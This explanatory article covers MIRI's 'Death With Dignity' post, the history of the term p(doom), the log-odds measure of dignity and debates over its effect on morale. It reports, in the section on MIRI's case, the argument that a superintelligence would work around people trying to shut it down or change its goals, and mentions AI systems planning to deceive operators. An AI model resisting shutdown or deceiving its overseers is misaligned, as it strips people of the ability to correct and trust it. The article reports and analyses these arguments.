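# MIRI's "Death With Dignity" Post and the Dispute over Publishing Doom Probabilities

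## MIRI and the origin of "p(doom)"

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though the exact event varies by speaker. Such numbers became common among AI researchers, executives and journalists in 2023, and people have argued ever since about whether they do any good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, is near the centre of that argument. In April 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post known as "Death With Dignity", that humanity would probably not survive advanced AI, and he proposed judging work by how much it raises the odds of survival. He has since asked people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures, but others who share his alarm defend the practice.

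### MIRI and its case for expecting extinction

MIRI, based in Berkeley, California, does research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They dropped that plan, and for most of its history the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In 2023 it shifted its focus to policy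 and public communication. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the dispute over p(doom) has taken place. Nate Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, is MIRI's president and plays a central role in setting its strategy, according to MIRI's biography *Nate Soares*. Rob Bensinger works on communications. Malo Bourgon was chief executive as of May 2026, according to MIRI's *Team* page. Yudkowsky's posts do not necessarily state MIRI's policy, though readers often assume they do.

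MIRI's *The Problem* begins its argument for extinction by claiming that AI progress has no reason to stall at the human level. Computers have tended to surpass the best humans at a task soon after becoming able to do it at all. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and could outplay every human within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add hardware far more easily than evolution could enlarge the skull, and an AI that improved its own design would speed up progress further. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, because completing a long project despite many surprises is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish re-plans around every move that obstructs it, without needing human feelings about winning. A far more capable system with a goal in the real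 world would have the same reason to work around people who tried to switch it off or change its goal.

MIRI argues that developers have no reliable way to choose what that goal will be. Developers do not write a modern neural network by hand; a training process adjusts it until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet tell from the result what it is aiming at. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it produced creatures with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until they invented junk food. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of good goals. Trial and error fails too, because the test that matters comes only when the system is strong enough to take over, and nobody would survive to correct a mistake. Even without hating people, a superintelligence with goals unrelated to human welfare would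 have other uses for the air, water and energy they live on, and a motive to remove anyone who could build it a rival. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that with anything like modern methods and current understanding, "building it anytime soon would be a death sentence."

### Credence, conditional probability and calibration

Soares's sentence is conditional, and much of the later dispute is about what happens to that condition when people reduce a view to a number. Three terms from probability make the dispute easier to follow.

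A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A traveller who is 80% confident that her train will arrive on time has a credence of 0.8 in that event. If she cares only about her average return, she should be willing to pay up to 80 pence for a ticket that pays one pound if the train is on time. Her credence reflects the information she has, so another traveller who has just heard about a signal failure can have a credence of 0.2 in the same event without either of them having made an error.

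Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose a commuter is late for work on 60% of snowy days and 10% of other days, and the forecast gives a 5% chance of snow tomorrow. His probability of being late given snow is 60%. His overall probability of being late weights both cases by how likely they are: 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.125, or 12.5%. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. The same sum applies to AI, where "built" stands for "someone builds superintelligence soon":

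P(doom) = P(doom | built) × P(built) + P(doom | not built) × P(not built)

The upright bar means "given". In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives soon, and puts the chance of extinction from AI at 95% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.05), or 41%. She could honestly give either "95%" or "41%" as her p(doom), and a friend who heard only one could badly misjudge what she believes. Soares's claim on the podcast is conditional and leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

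Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, because one dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

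### Where the term came from

The term p(doom) is an obvious use of the standard mathematical notation P(X), the probability of X. The earliest use that anyone has traced is in a LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, dated 25 May 2009. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that attention-seeking might be part of the answer, since the astronomer Martin Rees had drawn notice by giving a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. "Doom" in that exchange meant the end of the world in general, not from AI in particular, and the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock came up as another example of a forecast that kept failing.

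Tyler used the expression again on LessWrong in 2010, this time against the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that its incentives made it a poor source for estimates of the danger, because it raised money by offering to save the world. Readers voted the comment down, but people have continued to make the same charge. The term's origin is odd, because the first person on record as using it was accusing MIRI's circle of exaggerating the probability of doom.

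The next clear appearance is eleven years later, in MIRI's late-2021 dialogues with researchers who disagreed with it. On 6 November, Yudkowsky was chatting with Rohin Shah, a more optimistic AI safety researcher. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces the log. Shah had asked for a concrete story of disaster, and Yudkowsky had described a scaled-up game-playing system that begins to manipulate the people around it while its developers are still debating whether to let it trade stocks. Shah replied that he could see how this led to catastrophe if the programmers ignored the warning sign, and added in brackets that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that his overall probability might depend on it. He did not explain the expression, and Yudkowsky responded to the point without asking what it meant.

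That silence is the best evidence for the common guess that the shorthand was already circulating in private conversation by 2021. It is weak evidence, since anyone who knows the notation can work out what p(doom) means without having seen it before. Nobody has established whether Shah took the term from someone who remembered Tyler, picked it up from colleagues or made it up on the spot. One LessWrong reader searched for uses between 2010 and 2021 and found none. Tyler's status as the first user is also provisional, because it rests on his own recollection and on the oldest comment that searches have turned up, and an earlier one may exist. The dated comments and the time-stamped chat line are well documented, but any connection between them is conjecture.

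The term's spread is much better documented. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. In the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, began to warn publicly about AI. By July 2023 Australia's ABC News was explaining p(doom) to general readers as a dark in-joke that had turned serious, and in December Kevin Roose described it in *The New York Times* as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. People publicly gave figures that varied widely. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given figures of 99.9% and higher. An Australian rock band named its new record label p(doom) Records. The timing suggests fairly strongly that the new chatbots prompted the term's spread.

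After the expression became popular, Isaac King (2024) complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that it had become a shibboleth for people worried about existential risk and an easy target for those outside the group. People also came to associate it with Yudkowsky, whose pessimism was famous by then, though nothing on record suggests that he coined it. *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, says its writer had assumed for a while that Yudkowsky had more or less coined the concept, and was surprised to hear him call it unhelpful.

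### Two questions

The 2022 post and the dispute over p(doom) raise separate questions that are easy to confuse because the same people argue about both. One is how to work when you expect to fail, including what to aim for and how to tell a useful year from a wasted one if the most likely outcome is the same either way. Yudkowsky was already considering this question in the 2021 dialogues. He described "trying to die with more dignity" as a way to prepare for a miracle that nobody can foresee, since people who have done the sensible things are better placed to use good luck. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of his remarks, reproduces the passage.

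The other question is whether to tell people your odds. A researcher can judge her work by its effect on humanity's chances without ever publishing a figure, or give a figure to anyone who asks while finding talk of dignity useless or depressing. Still, the two questions developed together. In the chat with Shah, Yudkowsky offered to describe a scenario "in which we die with an unrealistic amount of dignity" at 17:32, and Shah typed "p(doom)" at 17:41.

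### Timeline

- November 2021: Shah writes "p(doom)" in his chat with Yudkowsky on the 6th. On the 11th MIRI publishes a discussion in which Yudkowsky speaks of dying with more dignity.
- 28 February 2022: Bensinger (2022), in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, opens a public question thread to close the series. MIRI puts the Shah log on its own site on 2 March.
- April 2022: Yudkowsky publishes the "Death With Dignity" post on LessWrong.
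- 2023: P(doom) reaches the general press after the release of GPT-4. MIRI makes policy and communications higher priorities than research.
- January 2024: King publishes his case against the term.
- 2025: MIRI posts *The Problem* (2025) on its website in February and on LessWrong on 5 August.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- September and October 2026: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 50%, on the condition that someone creates superintelligence.

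## What the "Death With Dignity" post proposes and how its measure works

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He began by claiming that humanity would not solve alignment in time, or even try very hard, and then asked what people who believed this should do. He proposed a substitute goal with its own unit of measurement, and followed it with questions and answers about how to behave.

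### From survival to dignity

The post only sketches Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew that it hadn't. He saw no chance that the schemes of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, would work before somebody built a lethal system. He expected Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would then ask what to do, and nobody would know, because detecting a dangerous intention doesn't tell anyone how to build a system without one. The managers would carry on because rivals were close behind and the evidence was open to doubt. If the more careful companies did stop, a less careful one would build the system perhaps a year later.

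Someone who accepts this picture may well stop working. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people often do nothing when they think no action has a decent chance of success, even if some actions would help more than others. They could try to change that habit, which is hard, persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, or replace the goal of survival with the goal of making survival more likely. The new goal allows for partial progress, which survival itself does not, because a person can raise the probability of survival a little this year even if everyone dies in the end.

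Yudkowsky recommends adopting a new goal, which he calls dignity. He prefers it to hope because beliefs depend on one another. A researcher who talks herself into trusting a doomed plan will also misjudge what AI systems are about to do and which warnings deserve attention. A substitute goal can also misdirect her work, for instance by rewarding effort that only looks impressive, but it doesn't distort her beliefs about the world.

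In all of Yudkowsky's examples, humanity still fails, but less badly than it could have. He counts it as more dignified if somebody warned the managers and they went ahead anyway than if nobody had looked for problems. He says MIRI's research also added dignity, because nobody knew beforehand that the problem would be too hard, and it would have been sadder to die wondering whether a serious attempt would have been enough.

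Dignity also puts people in a position to exploit good luck, a practical use Yudkowsky had given it in the 2021 dialogues. He warns readers against counting on such luck, even though he thinks his model of the situation must be wrong somewhere. When an engineer has mistaken ideas about rocketry, her rocket usually blows up early for a reason she hadn't considered, rather than flying further than planned.

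### Bits of dignity

The unit of dignity is a gain in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance of survival means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds of survival = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Log odds taken in base 2 are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A project that raises humanity's probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the log odds from about −9.96 to about −8.96, so it contributes about one bit.

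| Chance of survival | Odds of survival | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 1:499 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 10% to 20% | 1:9 to 1:4 | 1.17 | 10 |
| 25% to 50% | 1:3 to 1:1 | 1.58 | 25 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| 98% to 99% | 49:1 to 99:1 | 1.01 | 1 |

Yudkowsky describes a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" as worth one bit. The measure counts doublings of the odds, so doubling the probability adds about one bit only when the probability is small and almost equal to the odds. Doubling it from 25% to 50% adds about 1.6 bits, and doubling it from 50% to 100% would add infinitely many. The "0%" must also be rounded, because doubling a chance of exactly zero would leave it at zero.

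He calls log odds the scale on which "the logistic success curve is a straight line". He had explained this curve in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Plotting the chance of success against the quality of an effort gives a stretched S, nearly flat while the effort is hopeless, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones, and she wants Coral, a computer security expert, to advise its careless founder. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that advice doesn't add percentage points like that. If the odds against the project start at 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project started with a 15% chance, it could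 make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

Coral concludes that Amber should give up on the project, even though a fivefold improvement in the odds is 2.3 bits, a respectable amount of dignity by the standard of the 2022 post. The verdicts differ partly because Amber can back another drone company, whereas humanity has no other planet. That is a reason to keep working on survival at all, but it doesn't help someone choose between advising a reckless AI company and advising a fairly careful one. She is in much the same position as Amber, and Coral's advice to look for the steep part of the curve seems better than counting bits.

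It is uncertain whether equal efforts add equal numbers of bits. One reader of the post suggested a model in which they do. In this model, humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research passes some unknown threshold, and the actual quality varies randomly around an average, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Work that raises the average by a fixed amount then adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold lies. This result depends on the exact shape of the distribution, which nobody knows. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, had earlier looked for a scale of extinction risk on which equal steps would deserve equal resources. He considered log odds but admitted that he had no good case for minimising them, since statisticians favour the scale mostly for its mathematical convenience.

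### What a bit is worth

Ranking projects by bits gives the same order as ranking them by probability when their effects are known and they start from the same probability, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. The rankings can differ when the starting probabilities differ or the effects are uncertain.

With eight billion people alive, a one-bit gain that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves eight million of them in expectation, while a one-bit gain from 50% to 66.7% saves about 1.3 billion. The benefit of a small gain in log odds depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is proportional to p(1 − p) and is about 250 times as steep at 50% as at 0.1%. Yudkowsky seems to accept this in his own life. He says in the post that he fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, partly burned himself out doing so, and is now trying a little less hard. That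 makes sense if he cares about the slope, but he would have no reason to ease off if every bit were equally valuable. It is therefore safer to treat the bit as a unit of progress, much as someone can count her wealth in dollars without thinking that every extra dollar does her the same amount of good.

Maximising average log odds also gives strange results. Another reader gave an example in which a lottery decides, with equal chances, whether humanity's probability of survival will be 0.1% or 1%. Before the draw, the overall probability is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to a probability of only about 0.32%, which is worse. The ranking depends on whether one takes the logarithm before or after the draw. Someone who maximised average log odds would even prefer not to learn the result, because learning it would lower her expected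 score by 0.8 bits, although Yudkowsky designed the measure to keep people facing reality.

Yudkowsky replied that playing for log odds is a short-run guide, and compared it to careful gambling. Suppose a bet offers a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. The bet is favourable, but a gambler who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. If she expects more bets, she should stake only a small fraction of her money each time. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," Yudkowsky wrote, but he said that in the short term people should collect improvements that build on each other, at least until survival is no longer so unlikely.

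The arithmetic partly supports him. Starting at 0.1%, a project that adds one bit gains a tenth of a percentage point. Nine more such projects would bring survival to about 51%, and the tenth alone would add nearly 17 points, which it could not do without the other nine. But the reader who had raised the lottery pointed out that anyone who expects these gains should already be more optimistic, since a forecast has to include the help one can foresee. A person who still says 0.1% must think the other nine bits probably won't arrive. Yudkowsky predicts a handful of projects worth a few bits between them, then more bad news, then death, so on his forecast the first bit is unlikely to be followed by enough others to produce the larger gains.

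The pessimist may also have misjudged the odds. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that she is too gloomy and it is 30%. A project worth one bit in either case would raise the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and about 16 in the second, so roughly 95% of its expected benefit comes from the case she considers unlikely. If she were maximising expected value, she would therefore favour projects that work well if the outlook is better than it seems, but counting bits gives her no reason to prefer them.

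Finally, log odds don't measure how long humanity would survive. Howes noted that permanently halving an extinction risk of 50% a year adds two years on average, whereas halving a risk of 1% a year adds a hundred. Yet the first change gains more bits, 1.6 compared with 1.0 for the second. The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of the paper, the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because his model discounts each future century by the chance that humanity has already died out. Both results concern recurring dangers, so they have less force against Yudkowsky, who thinks of superintelligence as a test that humanity faces once.

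### Agreement between optimists and pessimists

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording, but he made one of the better arguments for bits. He thought people with very different views could agree more easily that a result was worth one bit than that it had halved the risk. Suppose he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and a breakthrough that both consider important lowers their estimates to 10% and 98%. Christiano would say the breakthrough had halved the risk, and Yudkowsky would say it had reduced it by about a hundredth. In log odds, the changes are 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, so the two would nearly agree on how much the breakthrough helped, even though they disagree about how much else humanity needs.

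Another reader compared the situation to two people opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. If they learn that the first digit is 3, they gain log₂10, or about 3.3 bits. If one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten, they will disagree about whether 6.6 or 30 bits remain, but they can agree on the progress so far.

The comparison assumes that both people recognise the digit as part of the right combination, but optimists and pessimists about AI often disagree about whether a piece of work is progress at all. The same reader suggested that both camps could accept one technique as progress: training a system on human judgements of its answers, which spares developers from writing out a goal by hand. But a pessimist who thinks the technique mainly teaches systems to look well behaved might give it no bits, or a negative number. Using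 bits can separate a dispute about one piece of work from a dispute about the general outlook, but it can't settle the dispute about the work. The example of the breakthrough was also hypothetical, and one participant in the discussion had never seen anybody estimate humanity's chances rigorously enough for the calculation to be useful.

### How to behave when failure is likely

In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky answers questions from imaginary readers. The first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight, as it does for a patient who refuses resuscitation. He says it does not, because giving up would not improve the odds of survival. He also doesn't ask anyone to stop grieving. He applied the measure similarly in the comments when someone asked about enhancing human intelligence so that better minds could work on alignment. He doubted there was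 time but favoured starting anyway, which he thought "a bit more dignified."

The next questioner asks whether she should act as though her clever scheme will work. If the arguments that it will almost certainly fail are right, she reasons, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky says no, because she would be planning for a world she doesn't believe she lives in. He also observes that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new unwelcome fact and lose count. Suppose a plan depends on three convenient, independent premises, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the plan would then have an even chance of working, its real chance is 0.4%, though someone who takes the premises for granted may feel that it is 50%.

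This arithmetic doesn't prove that she is wrong to try. If humanity's chance is otherwise 0.1%, a plan with a 0.4% chance would be a large improvement, and the plan's chance would be higher if its premises tend to be true together. Yudkowsky's case also depends on three other arguments. He says that in an unfamiliar field full of unforeseen difficulties, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work will in practice have almost no chance. He also says that people who answer objections with "otherwise we're doomed" tend to produce harmful schemes, which take money and talent from more realistic work. Finally, he argues that a stroke of luck is more likely to come from somewhere unexpected than to be the particular miracle a scheme requires.

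How persuasive these arguments are depends on whether one agrees with him that such estimates are badly inflated. Christiano, at least, agreed that insisting on the one route that could work often ruins an effort from the start. A person can still give some weight to a more hopeful model, such as one that puts the chance of survival at 30%, as long as they remember that the model has only a 10% chance of being right.

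Yudkowsky then advises against running through the streets wailing about doom, and says anyone who needs to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend. He argues that public panic teaches onlookers to associate belief in doom with people who can't control themselves, which would weaken everyone who holds that belief if a real opportunity appeared.

An imaginary reader argues that if panic is harmful, this reasoning justifies lying, either by telling people that things are fine to keep them calm or by exaggerating the hope to attract donations. Yudkowsky answers that this argument counts only the most direct consequences. He compares such lying to robbing a bank for the poor, where a sensible person also considers the damage to trust and what would happen if others did the same. When an opportunity comes, a group will need its supporters to understand the situation, but if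 it has lied to them, they will have no reason to believe it.

He also argues for speaking openly even though some listeners may react badly. He says he tried for a while to avoid frightening people, and it didn't particularly work. He believes that in the worlds where humanity survives, it does so partly because people talked about the danger. The argument about trust is persuasive on its own and would apply to an organisation with any view of the odds. The claim about surviving worlds is closer to a guess, since nobody can inspect them.

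The same concern with consequences leads him to reject unethical rescue schemes. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. If the world will end anyway, a person who breaks her principles to save it achieves nothing. This argument weakens as the chance of success rises, and Yudkowsky concedes that there might be something to discuss if the act would really save the world. He also argues that, whatever the odds, desperate people tend to choose plans whose flaws they have missed, so finding a terrible act that seems necessary is itself evidence of a mistake. He therefore describes himself as a relatively safe person to be around while the world is ending.

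One reader argued in the comments that dignity would mean nothing after extinction, and that people should break ordinary moral rules to improve the odds of survival by as little as one in 100,000. Others answered that nobody can reliably estimate effects that small and that people often get even the direction wrong. When the same reader proposed coercive ways of delaying AI, such as halting the supply of semiconductors, Yudkowsky asked what would happen after a delay of three or six years. The reader conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was then to do something bad and almost certainly die anyway, while damaging the reputations of people who were preparing for better luck. Another critic suspected that people sometimes cite unforeseen side effects because they don't want to break the rules and won't admit it. Even if that is true of some people, the side effects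 are just as likely.

### What was a joke

In the last exchange, someone notices the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and he calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters became that desperate. Asked how to decide which version to believe, he tells the reader to find out what is true. He had just said that people who might panic should have an easy way to retreat, and the joke provides one.

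It also confused people who had no wish to retreat. Bensinger responded with a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed before he posted it. He said the post contained two jokes, the title and the answer about April Fool's Day. The title was funny, he explained, because neither believing that humanity will probably die nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. He said the rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views in his usual colloquial style, including the "0%", which Yudkowsky did not mean literally, and that Yudkowsky was sincere in suggesting that others who shared his pessimism adopt the same outlook.

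Bensinger also addressed several ways readers might interpret the announcement. He confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, and that MIRI would plan accordingly. He said this was not very different from much of its past. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved. MIRI did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or to think in terms of dignity, and they could choose their own lines of research without his approval or Soares's. The few who had answered an earlier survey of Bensinger's gave widely differing figures.

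He could only guess why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did. Yudkowsky and Soares had grown gloomier over the years and less sure which actions would help most, and they had come to think that frank conversation across the wider community might improve the odds. It was odd to begin such a conversation with a joke that left some readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant what he said. The post has a rule against lying to keep people calm, so its "of course" is hard to defend except as a joke that most readers would recognize, and some readers did not recognize it as one.

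Critics who understood that Yudkowsky was serious could still accept his measure while rejecting the post's focus on dying. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that thinking about dying would not help him do it.

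## Whether the framing helps people keep working

Ladish's complaint was about morale. A reader could accept Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds and all of his advice about behaviour, and still want to stop working because of the talk of dying. That would be a serious failure, because Yudkowsky offered dignity partly as a way to keep people going.

### A goal within reach

Yudkowsky claims that people work better toward a goal they can reach. Without one, a researcher who expects extinction may stop trying. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how she might lie in bed depressed, or take a job at a technology company and spend the salary on short-term pleasures. As a reward for continuing to work, Yudkowsky promises a hundred dignity points to anyone who helps humanity earn one.

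A reader who defended the framing thought it also improved people's judgement. Someone comparing two plans that each leave survival at about 0% can't tell which one lowers the risk more, but she may sense that one is more dignified and choose that one. The reader acknowledged that this defence depends on people detecting dignity more reliably than small changes in probability. That is plausible when one plan is a serious attempt and the other is for show, but less so when both are honest research programmes, because her sense of dignity may then mostly reflect which programme her friends admire.

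The substitute goal is also meant to stop people from talking themselves into doomed plans. Another reader imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As the evidence against time travel grows, the stakes still seem too high for her to quit, so she keeps adopting plans that make sense only if time travel is possible. If she could settle for building a flying car, she could again make plans that fit known physics.

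### The reply that it amounts to giving up

The commenter AI_WAIFU replied that adopting this goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the best course of action was. AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, and did not want to survive and look back on having aimed so low. AI_WAIFU also predicted that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism" instead of the determined work Yudkowsky had in mind, and proposed thinking carefully, making a plan, putting on some rousing music and getting to work.

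Bensinger, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, liked both the post and the reply. He read AI_WAIFU as disputing a claim about motivation, not the probability of doom. He thought Yudkowsky was worried about people losing sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU was worried about them losing the will to work. Bensinger advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, since people know their own minds best. He would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future. This is consistent with his earlier statement that MIRI did not require its researchers to think in these terms.

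Individual differences don't answer every objection. Another critic accepted that humanity was probably doomed but argued that aiming for dignity instead of survival would lead to worse plans. Suppose your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and you don't know how to break in. You could look for dignified ways to try to open the door, or you could look for a way to get her out while remembering that you will probably fail. The critic thought you would find better plans the second way, even by the standard of dignity, because it is too easy to convince yourself that you have tried. Yudkowsky had made the same point years before in an essay warning against "trying to try".

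In principle, a token effort earns no dignity, because Yudkowsky measures dignity by how much an action improves humanity's odds of survival. But nobody can measure that improvement in practice, so people have to score their own efforts. It is doubtful that they would do so honestly, especially if they adopted the goal because they needed encouragement.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish said his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He wanted a phrase that suggested a careful, engaged player, so *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrows one from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, which his friend Eli Rose had brought up in conversation.

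In *Magic*, each player draws a new card every turn and tries to reduce the other's life total to zero. An "out" is a draw, or a failure by the opponent to draw something, that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will draw one more card before she loses. Her opponent has five life points, and two of the 40 cards left in her deck are spells that deal three points of damage. She could hold her creatures back to protect them, but then no card she could draw would let her win. If she attacks now and deals two points of damage, drawing either spell would win the game, which gives her a 2/40, or 5%, chance.

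To find that move, the player has to admit that ordinary play will lose, list the cards that could change the result, and arrange the game so that drawing one of them would win. She doesn't have to believe she will draw it. Ladish liked this combination of realism and effort, and he wanted people to keep hoping for a good future because that hope helped him get up in the morning.

Ladish conceded that nobody can count the outs for AI as a player can count the cards left in a deck. He said that playing to your outs might therefore mean spending most of your time looking for them, by searching for new alignment strategies, finding exceptionally talented researchers or working on policies that slow the race between developers. Commenters doubted that the analogy still held. One suggested that anyone adopting it should first imagine somebody screaming at them repeatedly that they will never know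 all their outs. A supposed out may not be one, and there may be many others that nobody has noticed, so a player who sacrifices everything for one card may ruin a better chance. Another commenter argued that if one of your outs is that the next few turns go better than you fear, sound general play will usually beat a gamble. On that view, the slogan adds nothing to the advice to learn more about the game.

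Critics also feared that the slogan would encourage reckless plans. Buying time, for example, can look like an out, and harmful ways to buy time are easy to think of. Such a plan can seem rational to someone who assumes, perhaps without noticing, that there is no other way to avoid losing. One critic expected most readers to benefit from Ladish's post but said that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves alignment, so the harm done by a few readers could outweigh the good done by many. Another pictured a hundred people, with no shared leadership, each playing to a different out and getting in each other's way.

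Ladish answered that finding outs was no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, since anyone who doesn't know how to win will probably lose under either framing. He expected that in most futures where humanity survives, some people will have identified outs and played to them. He knew of none himself, but was working on things that an out might require. He answered the concern about recklessness with Yudkowsky's own argument that violent or crazy schemes rarely work. He added that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attack killed more than a dozen people.

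Ladish's stronger argument was that too few people were trying to think of good plans at all, and that this was a bigger problem than people thinking of dangerous ones. He may well be right about which is more common, but the critic's point was that a reckless researcher could discredit everybody's work, whereas the field loses only one person's work when a researcher is discouraged. Neither side had figures. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, but not very confident that his own phrase would be a good replacement for people in general.

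### What readers reported

The evidence about the post's effect on effort comes from personal accounts, which are mixed. One commenter said that the post, together with a research report describing an unworkable alignment strategy, had persuaded them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts would manage it. Another found the thought of dying soon motivating and was considering leaving a well-paid job to work on preventing catastrophe. But a third said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. In a separate discussion, someone who put the probability of doom within 20 years at about 90% said their drastic response had been to become too depressed to take another job as stressful as their last.

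The most worrying report came from Ladish, who had spoken the day before to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had "taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. The complaint was also about years of criticism of people's plans, which a kinder slogan would not have changed.

These reports can't show whether the post led to more alignment work or less. People who comment on LessWrong are unusually engaged, and someone who quietly gives up is unlikely to come back and say so. Most of the reports also don't separate the effect of believing that doom is likely from the effect of calling the response "dignity". For instance, the commenter who took up alignment work was moved by learning that nobody had a solution, and might have reacted the same way to a post with a different title.

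A climate activist who joined the discussion described similar trouble in that movement. Depression had become so paralysing that organisers treated it as a threat to the campaign and set up training and task forces to deal with it. They asked people which activities they found rewarding enough to keep up for another decade. The activist said this was working, and that the kind of hope that leads to action had turned out not to require optimism. This is also testimony, but it comes from people who had tried to solve the problem as a group.

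### A survey of people working on large risks

Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, discussed a survey by his team in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. The team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. The median respondent chose six psychological challenges from a list.

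| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind at the end of the day | 68% |
| Secretly fearing they aren't good enough for the job | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety about their work | 54% |
| Challenges at least moderately reduce effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

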